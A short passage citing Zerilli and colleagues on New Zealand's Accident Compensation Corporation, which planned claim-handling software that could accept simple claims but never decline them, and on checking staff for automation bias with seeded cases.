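Zerilli and colleagues describe a system with such a limit. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers the cost of injuries, receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018 it was planning software that could accept simple claims but not decline any. Staff would decide the rest, so nobody would have to spot a wrong refusal by the software. Staff might still come to treat a claim as suspect because the software had not accepted it, and the corporation could use seeded cases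 to check whether this happens.
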